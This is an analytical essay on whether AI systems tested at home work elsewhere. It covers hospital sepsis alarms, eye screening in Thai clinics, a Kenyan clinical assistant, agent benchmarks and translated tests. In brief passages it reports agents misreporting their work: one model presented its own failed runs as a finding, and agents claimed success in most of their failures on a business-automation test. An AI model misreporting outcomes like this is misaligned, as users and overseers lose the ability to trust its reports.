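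Epic's experience supports the first part of this proposal. AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and thresholds from 14 to 37 across the four health systems, so no single outside test could have predicted the results at all four. The evidence for repeating the test is more mixed. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), from a team that includes employees of the software company Dedalus, followed locally trained models at two German hospitals. The AUROC for sepsis didn't change significantly from year to year. The predicted probabilities drifted away from the true rates, but not enough to make the models less useful for decisions. But the paper also cites a sepsis model that a hospital had to turn off after its alert rate more than doubled during the COVID-19 pandemic.

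The practical objection is that many hospitals lack the staff and data to do this. Mass General Brigham trained its version on about 250,000 patient encounters, and its staff had to match each model input to the right entries in local records. Its two smallest hospitals together had 102 cases of sepsis in five and a half months. A hospital with 51 cases that measured a sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so it couldn't tell whether the alarm catches half of all cases or 70%. Small hospitals can pool their data with larger ones in the same system, but the larger hospitals will then dominate the result. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis models without testing them internally.

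A local test can also repeat mistakes made by the hospital's doctors. Under Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. If doctors at a hospital overlook a certain kind of patient, the local records will show those patients as not having sepsis. Tuning the model on these records could teach it to overlook them too, and the local test would count the absence of an alarm as correct. Finding those cases would take a review of patients' charts, preferably by someone who doesn't share the local doctors' habits.

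For these reasons, the word "replaced" in the title of Youssef and colleagues' paper goes too far. The 2021 test was a local validation for Michigan and an external one for Epic, and it mattered to other hospitals because the researchers published it. A small hospital with few complex patients can learn more from published results at similar hospitals than from 51 cases of its own.

A hospital can still run a simpler check by recording whether each of 200 flagged patients turns out to have sepsis. If 20% do, the margin of error is about six percentage points. That is precise enough to decide whether the alarms are worth answering, though it wouldn't show how many cases the alarm had missed.

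## AI assistance in Thai and Kenyan clinics

Testing a sepsis alarm on a hospital's own records can show how accurate its scores are, but not whether it suits the way people work. Google learned this in Thailand with a system that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok. Nurses elsewhere photograph patients' eyes at check-ups and send the pictures to a specialist, who can take up to ten weeks to reply, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google's AI system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

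### Accurate readings and rejected images

In tests on stored images, the system detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy. One of those tests, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, so it covered patients from the right country. But every image was gradable, meaning clear enough to diagnose from.

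Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses using the system in 11 Thai clinics. They visited regularly over eight months, as Beede (2020) recounts in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system was designed to reject images below a certain quality, and it rejected more than a fifth of the photos the nurses took.

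Patients with a rejected image were told to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Some nurses believed the rejected images showed healthy eyes and spent time retaking or editing them. The system also had to upload each image for processing. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours because the internet was slow.

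Rejections can change the value of a screening programme without changing the system's measured accuracy. Let $r$ be the share of patients with an unreadable image, $p$ the share with the disease, $s$ the system's sensitivity and $a$ its false-alarm rate. If the clinic refers everyone with an unreadable image, then

$$\text{share referred} = r + (1-r)\,[\,p\,s + (1-p)\,a\,].$$

Suppose 10% of patients have the disease, sensitivity is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. If the system can grade every patient's images, the clinic refers 135 patients in 1,000, and two thirds of them have the disease. If the system rejects the images of 20% of patients and the clinic refers those patients too, it refers 308 in total, and only 30% have the disease (assuming the disease is equally common among patients with unreadable images). A test on gradable images would measure the same sensitivity in both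 cases.

A test that kept the unreadable images could have estimated the rejection rate. It couldn't have shown how nurses would respond to a rejection, because they had taken the stored photographs for a human to read. Photographs also couldn't show the speed of a clinic's internet connection or the cost of a second journey.

In response, Beede's team stopped automatically referring patients with unreadable images to an ophthalmologist. They had eye specialists review those images alongside the patients' medical records first, which reduced unnecessary journeys without any change to the model.

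### The Thai trial and wider use

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020. This is probably the trial that Beede's team worked alongside. Retina specialists in the region checked every image as a precaution, and a separate panel of specialists provided the diagnoses treated as correct.

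| Vision-threatening retinopathy | Google's system | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |

The system read images about as well in Thai clinics as the earlier tests had suggested, and it missed fewer serious cases than the specialists did. The gap between testing and clinical use was in the steps around reading the images. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines referrals for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, unreadable images and poor eyesight, so it can't be used to work out how many referrals the system's quality threshold caused.

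In 2024, Google licensed the model to companies in India and Thailand that aimed to provide 6 million screenings over ten years (Google, *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*). The target for Thailand is about 1 million (*Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy*, 2025). By March 2026, Google and its partners in India, Thailand and Australia had provided over a million screenings in all (Hassidim and Chou, *Google Research at The Check Up*, 2026).

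The number of screenings doesn't show how many patients went on to get treatment. A trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania came closer to measuring that. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that, of the people who needed a referral, 35.9% saw a specialist within eight weeks after AI-supported screening, compared with 18.2% after standard screening.

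If a hypothetical screening program had the Thai sensitivity and the Tanzanian attendance rate, about 33% of people with serious disease ($0.914 \times 0.359$) would reach a specialist. Reading every image perfectly would raise that only to 36%, while getting everyone with a referral to attend would raise it to 91%.

### An assistant built around the clinic

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, designed its AI assistant with its own clinicians. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a supervised internship. The first version of the assistant, AI Consult, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits.

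*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which runs in the background. Each time a clinician finishes part of the patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks it and returns a green tick, a yellow bell or a red alert. The clinician can ignore a yellow bell but must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, and can still reject the advice. Penda's instructions to the model include Kenyan guidelines, information on local diseases and the clinics' own procedures.

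Many of the faults that Penda fixed had little to do with medical knowledge:

| Problem | When Penda found it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Advice came after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient | Before launch | Check each part of the record as the clinician leaves it |
| Acknowledging one red alert could set off another | Before launch | Stop acknowledgements from triggering a new check |
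| Replies became slow when many clinicians used the tool at once | After launch, by watching clinicians | Rewrite the code, cutting the average wait to under three seconds |
| Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines | After launch | Coach them to write during the visit |

Penda also relaxed the threshold for alerts about missing medical history. The alerts weren't unreasonable, but meeting all of them would have required too big a change in how the clinics kept records.

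### Effects on errors

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their counts for clinicians with and without the tool add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

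In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that raters found diagnostic errors in roughly 29% of visits with the tool, compared with 35% without it, and treatment errors in roughly 49%, compared with 57%.

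The physicians judged care only from written records. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better records of the same care. The raters also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. When GPT-4.1 graded the visits, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had already checked the notes, so the clinicians had in effect written them to meet a similar model's standards.

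OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and helped with the analysis, and seven of the 18 authors worked there. Penda had built the tool, so both organisations had an interest in the results. But the random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much those interests could have affected the comparison.

Visits also took longer with AI Consult, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the calls.

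### What support for clinicians changed

In the first month, clinicians had training but little further encouragement. With the tool, diagnostic errors were 6% lower and treatment errors 4% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Penda found that clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, even though most of the alerts seemed sound.

It then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, offered personal coaching and told clinicians how their response to alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group. The share stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them.

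Korom and colleagues treat the larger error reductions after the first month as evidence that active support works. Active support probably helped, but during that month Penda also made the tool faster and revised its instructions, and clinicians had time to get used to it. A rough calculation from the published margins of error also suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two periods about 7% of the time for treatment errors and 18% for diagnostic errors.

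One infant died after a clinician may have missed the AI tool's alerts. Early in the first month, the infant came to a clinic with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing, but red alerts weren't yet reliably visible on clinicians' screens, and Penda couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen them. A test of the model's answers would have counted this case as a success, but the reviewers judged that correct use of the tool might have prevented the death.

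### The randomised trial that followed

A second trial, sponsored by the health non-profit PATH and funded by the Gates Foundation, tested whether patients did better. It ran from April to July 2025 with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of other patients. The difference was not statistically significant.

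Kenyan family physicians again preferred the notes and treatment plans of clinicians with the tool, without knowing which group they came from. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) puts the cost at 4 cents per patient. It also mentions a 23% fall in treatment failures, which was not significant either. That figure is hard to reconcile with the rates of 2.2% and 2.0% unless it comes from a statistical adjustment.

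The trial was too small to rule out an effect on patients. With about 4,800 people in each group, the margin of error runs from roughly 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more, and allowing for patients who share clinicians widens it further. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because serious failures are rare in primary care. The evidence that the tool improves decisions is fairly good, but its effect on health is still unknown.

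### Whether on-site study finds failures early

Both projects support the claim that watching people work uncovers failures that other tests miss. How early it uncovers them depends on when the watching starts and how closely the conditions match ordinary use.

Google's system already had the European safety approval that Thailand accepts when Beede and colleagues observed it in clinics. They found the problems late in development but well before a million screenings, while specialists were checking every image. Penda began testing much earlier and fixed several faults before launch. Its pilot was in the right setting but too small to reveal the slow replies, which appeared only when dozens of clinicians used the tool at once.

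Neither project compared its approach with a launch that skipped the on-site work, so we don't know how many failures that work prevented. But finding a failure can take little effort. A few mornings in a clinic with a slow connection would probably have been enough to notice the queue.

The developers' home country probably doesn't explain what they missed either. Many of the researchers behind the 2019 image test were Thai, but they also used only gradable images. Penda's staff work in Nairobi, but they didn't foresee the slowdown. In both cases, the unfamiliar setting was a busy clinic using the finished product, which can be unfamiliar even to people who live nearby.

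By the same reasoning, Penda's clinics are now AI Consult's familiar setting. Both Kenyan studies took place in these clinics, which have electronic records, a dedicated technical team and years of experience with similar software. Korom and colleagues say that other health systems need their own tests. A public clinic that adopted the software without the coaching might get results closer to those of the first month, or worse.

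### Medical questions from Africa

Developers often test a chatbot's medical knowledge on questions from US licensing exams. Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) created an African alternative, *AfriMed-QA*. It has 15,275 questions in 32 specialties from more than 500 contributors in 16 countries, according to *KGARevion* (2024), which used it to test an AI agent that answers medical questions.

A model could score lower on these questions than on American ones without knowing less about African medicine. The African questions might be harder, or the model might have seen the American ones in training, since exam questions circulate widely online. *KGARevion* considers it unlikely that the model it tested had seen the AfriMed-QA questions, because they came from health systems whose data weren't online and the model predated the dataset. Newer models may have trained on the dataset, which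 was released in 2024, so a high score from one of them would be less convincing than the same score from an older model.

A cleaner test would change only the location in a question. A child with a fever in western Kenya needs a malaria test, while a child in Boston with the same symptoms and no history of travel probably doesn't. If a model gives the Boston answer in both places, neither the question's difficulty nor memorised exam questions can easily explain the mistake.

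Such questions could cover some of the changes Penda's clinicians still wanted in AI Consult. Penda had already adapted the tool to Kenya, but the clinicians asked for closer agreement with Kenyan guidelines on meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure, and for advice limited to medicines they could get. Korom and colleagues found that written instructions did much to adapt a general model. Singapore's health ministry is instead retraining Google's MedGemma model for local use, according to Hassidim and Chou.

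Chatbots that answer exam questions well may still not help much in practice. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a February 2026 study in which chatbots identified the condition 95% of the time when given medical scenarios directly. When people described the same kind of scenario in conversation, accuracy fell below 35%. The chatbots recommended the right action, such as calling a doctor, 56% of the time on their own and about 44% of the time with people. Questions written by African doctors would have the same limitation if researchers gave them directly to the model. To avoid it, researchers would need patients or clinical officers to type in the symptoms themselves, omissions included.

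## AI agents tested on their developers' own kind of work

Medical exam questions test what a model knows, but an AI agent must also complete tasks. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it open files, run programs and use websites, and it looks at the result of each step before choosing the next. Programmers build these agents, and the best-known agent tests consist of programming tasks.

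### SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent gets a report of a bug that the project's programmers have already dealt with, along with the code as it stood before their fix, and has to fix the bug itself. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this set became a standard part of announcements of new models.

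OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explains the decision. Engineers had audited 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In about a third of the 138, the hidden tests required details that the problem description left out. One test expected a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

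Some of the answers were also in the models' training data, because the projects and their bug fixes are public. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce fixes or problem descriptions from memory. The driving planners had similarly memorised streets that appeared in both training and testing.

Flawed tests lower the score and memorised answers raise it. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so an agent relying on skill alone would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written, and in at least one case it drew on memorised release notes. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore result from either better programming or more memorisation.

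Neither reason concerns the test's narrowness, and OpenAI recommended replacing it with another programming test, SWE-bench Pro. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, also covers only programming but sets a higher standard. It grades whether a project's maintainer would accept the agent's change, which usually takes more than passing the tests. In Anthropic's November comparison, the company's own Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%.

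Even a perfect test on open-source projects would leave out much of what programmers do. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) lists omissions such as private code the model has never seen, a team's own conventions, and the many extra tools on a typical programmer's machine. It goes too far in claiming that a benchmark score carries no information about work the benchmark didn't test. Its advice to use scores to rule out weak models would be pointless if that were true. It also gives no measurements of how much agents' performance drops on private code.

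### Agent tests and the labour market

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared agent tests with the jobs people do. They sampled 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks and used a language model to match each one to occupations and skills in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of jobs. On 90 tasks that people also checked, agreement was about 90%.

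The vast majority of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Other mostly digital fields, whose work an agent could also attempt, had very few tasks.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of agent test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Two skills, getting information and working with computers, also took up a disproportionate share of the tasks, while dealing with other people barely featured.

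A test with more tasks can cover fewer kinds of work. SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks touched 13% of the broad job families in O*NET. GDPval, an OpenAI test whose tasks come from professionals in many fields, touched 48% with 220 tasks.

The concentration may be somewhat exaggerated. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues classify only eight of the 43 benchmarks, with about a third of the tasks, as software engineering. Some of the remaining skew presumably comes from scientific, office and web tasks that the language model also matched to computing jobs, and a task done on a computer is easy to mistake for computing work.

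Programming tests may also be relevant to other jobs. According to *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), only 12.2% of occupations focus on engineering, but 82.5% require programming skills, and agents in many fields work mainly by writing code. An agent might prepare a budget by writing a short program, for example. A programming test could show whether the agent can write a program that runs, but not whether it would notice that last year's figures left out a department.

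### Tests of other kinds of work

Several newer tests cover more than programming. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design, video and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's success rate was 2.5% when the test came out and has risen to 15.8%, with Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, in which each project comes with a large set of emails, meeting transcripts and data. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* gives the same model's result on the hardest part of the first FrontierCode, a programming test.

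| Test | Kind of work | What counts as success | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode, hardest part | Programming | The code works and meets the standards of a real product | 29.3% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | Human judges rate the work at least as good as a paid professional's | 15.8% |
| AA-Briefcase | Multi-week office projects | The work meets every criterion | 3% |

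The tests in this table differ in difficulty and strictness, so the scores alone don't show that the agent gets worse as the work gets further from programming. Requiring an agent to meet every criterion produces a low score in any field, and a programming test with dozens of criteria per task might also yield 3%. Measuring any such transfer gap would take programming and office tasks that skilled people find equally hard, scored in the same way.

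The designers of these tests also disagree about what a test should represent. *JobBench* (2026) uses the tasks that experts say they would most like to hand over. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that matching a test to the whole economy is a mistake, because the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from the few sectors where the best models pay for themselves. They deliberately leave government, real estate and insurance out of their benchmark. Six of its 11 fields are chip design, hardware design, cybersecurity, software engineering and two branches of AI research.

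That is a sensible way to track the best models, but it can't show whether an agent will handle an insurer's claims properly. The argument is also partly circular. AI is more likely to become valuable in the fields where developers test and improve it, so limiting tests to today's most promising fields may help keep AI from becoming valuable in others.

### How the test machine affects an agent's choices

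The computer a tester uses to run an agent can also affect the result. An agent usually receives the names of its operating system and working folder. For *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026), Microsoft gave four models the same prompts on Linux and Windows. Several chose .NET (Microsoft's programming platform) on Windows but Python or Node.js on Linux for the same task.

In another test, Microsoft checked whether an agent would choose Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, when the prompt didn't name a provider. It did, but the user account on the test machine was called "azureuser", so "azure" appeared in every file path the agent saw. Folder names such as "poc", for proof of concept, also seemed to have an effect. Agents working in those folders skipped login checks and simplified error handling, as though the code would be thrown away.

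A test machine at Microsoft is more likely than most to have "azure" in its file paths, so this is a small example of a developer's surroundings getting into a test. The account name is easier to change than a city or a hospital. A tester can rename the account, repeat the prompt and count how often the agent still chooses Azure. Microsoft doesn't report having done this and says it couldn't tell whether the name was responsible. Even with 50 runs under each name, the difference between choosing Azure 60% of the time and 40% of the time would only just stand out from chance.

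The computer used for testing can make an agent look better or worse than it would to users. Microsoft says models are more fluent with Linux's command line than with the Windows equivalent, so tests run only on Linux may overstate how well an agent works for Windows users. But test machines often lack the tools that point out mistakes as a programmer types, so an agent may do worse there than on an ordinary programmer's computer. The article gives no scores for either effect.

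Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the test environment usually has little effect on benchmark scores unless something in it is broken. Changing the software that connects the model to its tools mattered far more, shifting scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. This is compatible with Microsoft's finding that the operating system affected choices the prompt had left open, such as which programming language to use. A SWE-bench task already fixes the language and the project, so the operating system has little left to influence.

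### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether agents could do its staff's jobs. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the organisation gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much context as a new employee, plus its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt without human help.

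Epoch scored the results against the standards it applies to its own staff, with 100% meaning it could safely hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came top with 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that this score doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the missing third may be the hardest part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

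*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the results Epoch published in November for newer models. None of the six models met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The models also ranked their own output above better work by people, so an LLM judge might have missed many of the failures that Epoch's staff caught.

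An organisation choosing between the two models by the index would have seen no reason to prefer either. A single index can hide differences of this kind. Lee describes an earlier case in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, by 164 to 167.

The 17-point gap is a rough figure, though. If the November round had about as many tasks as October's, four tasks on which the models differed by 47 points each could account for the whole gap, and the models might have scored differently on a second attempt at those tasks.

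The finding that no model passed any task may also partly reflect which tasks were kept in the collection. By October, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task that AI learns to do, only tasks that it fails will remain.

It is even less clear that the models failed because Epoch's workflow was unfamiliar. Epoch's house style and internal files were new to them, but Epoch studies AI, and staff at AI companies also design experiments on language models, analyse the data and write up the results. Unfamiliarity can't fully explain why agents fall short on work this close to their developers' own. The tasks also differed from ordinary benchmarks in that they were more open-ended and people graded them to a professional standard.

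Epoch was also testing in a setting it knew well. It wrote the tasks, knew what good answers looked like and judged the results by its own taste. The test is therefore a good guide to whether Epoch should use an agent, just as a hospital's trial of a sepsis alarm is a good guide for that hospital. A law firm or a tax office can copy the method, but it shouldn't expect the same scores or even the same ranking of agents.

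### Other languages and other countries' paperwork

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared agent tests with the American labour market, so a test that matched their figures perfectly could still be a poor guide to work in Kenya or Japan. Tests that cover many occupations can also be American in their details. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes a GDPval task in which the agent answers a question about the Thrift Savings Plan, a retirement scheme for US government employees. An agent could do well on this task without knowing anything about pensions in other countries.

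The 2025 MAPS benchmark translated tasks from four existing agent tests, including SWE-bench, into eleven languages. Agents were generally less accurate and less secure than in English. The size of the drop varied with the kind of task and tended to grow with the amount of translated text. A bug report translated into Korean still refers to the same code, so programming tests are a particularly poor way to find out how an agent copes with another language. The results are too old to show how large the gap is for current models.

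Translating a test doesn't change the task, so a translated test has the same limits for agents as for chatbots. A Japanese form often asks for a person's name in both the usual characters and a phonetic script, and an agent that has practised only on American forms might put the same text in both boxes. A test has to use the Japanese form to catch that mistake. A fair comparison would give the same agent a Japanese form and an American form that people in each country find equally easy, with English instructions for both. If the agent did worse on the Japanese form, the language of the instructions couldn't be the reason.

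### Whether programming dominates because it is easy to check

Developers may test agents on programming because they know it, or because a computer can mark the answers. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues favour the second explanation, attributing the focus on programming to "methodological convenience" because test designers prefer tasks that are easy to state and results that are easy to check. Open-source projects are especially convenient because programmers have already written the bug report, the fix and many of the tests.

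The two explanations lead to different predictions about work that is easy to check but isn't programming. If familiarity were the main cause, tests of such work should be rare, but there are plenty of them. WorkArena, which covers office software, and WebShop, which covers online shopping, together have 29,084 tasks, more than all eight software engineering benchmarks in the study. Many of those tasks are near-copies, so the count exaggerates their variety. Companies also use such tests. On its launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

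Agents are seldom tested on some of the work that developers know well but can't easily check, and they do relatively badly at other work of this kind. AI companies plan research, interpret experiments and manage people every day, yet management accounts for only 1.4% of the tasks in agent tests. In Epoch's October test, the agents did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on designing experiments and interpreting results. Ease of checking could also explain these results, if developers train agents mostly on tasks that a computer can mark.

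Programming probably dominates these tests mainly because programs are easy to check. But that doesn't explain why SWE-bench used only Python, since programs in other languages are just as easy to check. Familiarity may also affect which faults testers notice. Programming turned out to be harder to mark than it looked, and OpenAI needed at least six experienced engineers to review each audited problem. An AI company has many people who can see that a programming test is rejecting correct answers, but far fewer who would notice the same fault in a bookkeeping test.

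The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If developers simply don't know accounting or law, recruiting accountants and lawyers to write tasks would help. If the obstacle is marking the answers, developers also have to pay people to mark them for each new model, as with GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

Users in those fields face the same difficulty when they rely on an agent. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes an automatically graded test of tasks that span several business applications. In one analysis, the agent had reported success in 72% of the failures by Anthropic's Opus, 84% of those by GPT-5.4 and 91% of those by Google's Gemini. A programmer can often catch a false report by running the code, but someone who asked an agent to update customer records may not find out until a customer complains.

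## Can results at home predict results elsewhere?

Testing a robotaxi in a new city or an agent in a bookkeeper's office takes time, money and local people. Developers could skip much of this work if a system's score at home predicted its score elsewhere.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to recognise images. They tested each model on data like its training data and on data from a different source, then plotted one accuracy against the other. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line. In one case, they trained 162 models to classify satellite photographs from 2002 to 2013 and also tested them on photographs from 2016 to 2018. The line accounted for 98% of the variation among the models.

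The line appears once both accuracies are on a stretched scale:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy elsewhere}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy at home})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. It makes the step from 98% to 99% count for more than the step from 60% to 61%. With invented values of $a = -0.7$ and $b = 1$, three models might score as follows:

| Model | Accuracy at home | Accuracy elsewhere |
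|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 72% |
| B | 95% | 83% |
| C | 98% | 91% |

The three models rank the same in both places, so a buyer who has to choose one of them can rely on the home scores. But model C makes over four times as many errors away from home, and the buyer can't tell from its 98% home score whether it is good enough to use elsewhere.

Drawing the line requires results from the new setting, because $a$ and $b$ depend on that setting. Once a developer has tested several models there, it can estimate how the next one will do. Miller and colleagues add that if results follow a line for one change of setting, they are likely to follow one for similar changes.

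The line also describes models that learned from the same home data. Face recognition algorithms from East Asia and the West probably learned from different faces, and their ranking reversed between the two groups. A buyer comparing products from different countries therefore can't assume their results will fall on a line.

For some changes of setting, there was no linear relationship between accuracy at home and accuracy elsewhere. Among models that detected tumours in tissue images with 95% accuracy at home, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Some of the spread may also arise because images from the same slide resemble each other, which reduces the effective size of the test set.

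### From English to other languages

Developers rely on a similar prediction when they translate an English test and use it to rank language models in Swedish. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Gold vs. Translation* by comparing 29 models' results on machine translations of MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, with their results on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages.

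Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement, is roughly the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.89 for tests that overlapped with MMLU's school and university subjects down to 0.51 for facts about Sweden. The translated test therefore matched the other test's order for about 19 in 20 pairs at best and three in four at worst. The Swedish facts test was the only one without multiple-choice answers, so its format may explain part of the difference.

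Even 0.51 may overstate how well the translated test predicts results, because the models ranged from under 1.7 billion parameters to 70 billion or more, and a huge model will beat a tiny one on almost any test. When Thellmann and colleagues controlled for size and general command of the language, the translated scores still clearly helped to predict results on four of the seven native test sets. The evidence was marginal for two others, and the scores did not significantly improve predictions for the seventh, on Swedish facts.

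Results from Brazil are similar. *MTEB-BR* (2026) ranks models that turn text into numbers for search and comparison. Across 55 models, the correlation between international and Brazilian Portuguese rankings was 0.75. Models outside the international top tier rarely led in Portuguese, so the international ranking is a useful first filter.

A model can keep its rank and still change in ways that matter to a user. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) translated customer-service tasks for AI agents into five languages used in Southeast Asia. On average, agents completed 62% of the tasks in English and 51% when the conversation, tools, rules and records were all in the local language. Kimi-K2.5 came first in both settings. But for another model, Qwen3, retail was the best field in English, with 59% of tasks completed, and the worst in the local languages, with 25%. A shop that chose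 Qwen3 to serve customers in those languages because of its English retail results would have been misled.

Testing a model in one unfamiliar setting may not show how well it will do in others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues tested two families of language models on several unfamiliar datasets in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025). Once they controlled for performance at home, doing well on one dataset sometimes went with doing well on another and sometimes with doing badly, depending on the model.

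### When a cue works only at home

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model relied on the tube. This is a spurious correlation, a cue that predicts the answer in the original setting but may not elsewhere.

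Suppose three hospitals each have 500 X-rays of collapsed lungs and 500 of lungs that haven't collapsed, and 25 of the lungs that haven't collapsed have a tube for another reason. One model examines only the lung and is right 85% of the time at all three hospitals. Another checks only for a tube.

| Hospital | Collapsed lungs with a tube | Lung model | Tube model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 450 of 500 | 85% | 92.5% |
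| Second (most X-rays follow treatment) | 400 of 500 | 85% | 87.5% |
| Third (most X-rays precede treatment) | 50 of 500 | 85% | 52.5% |

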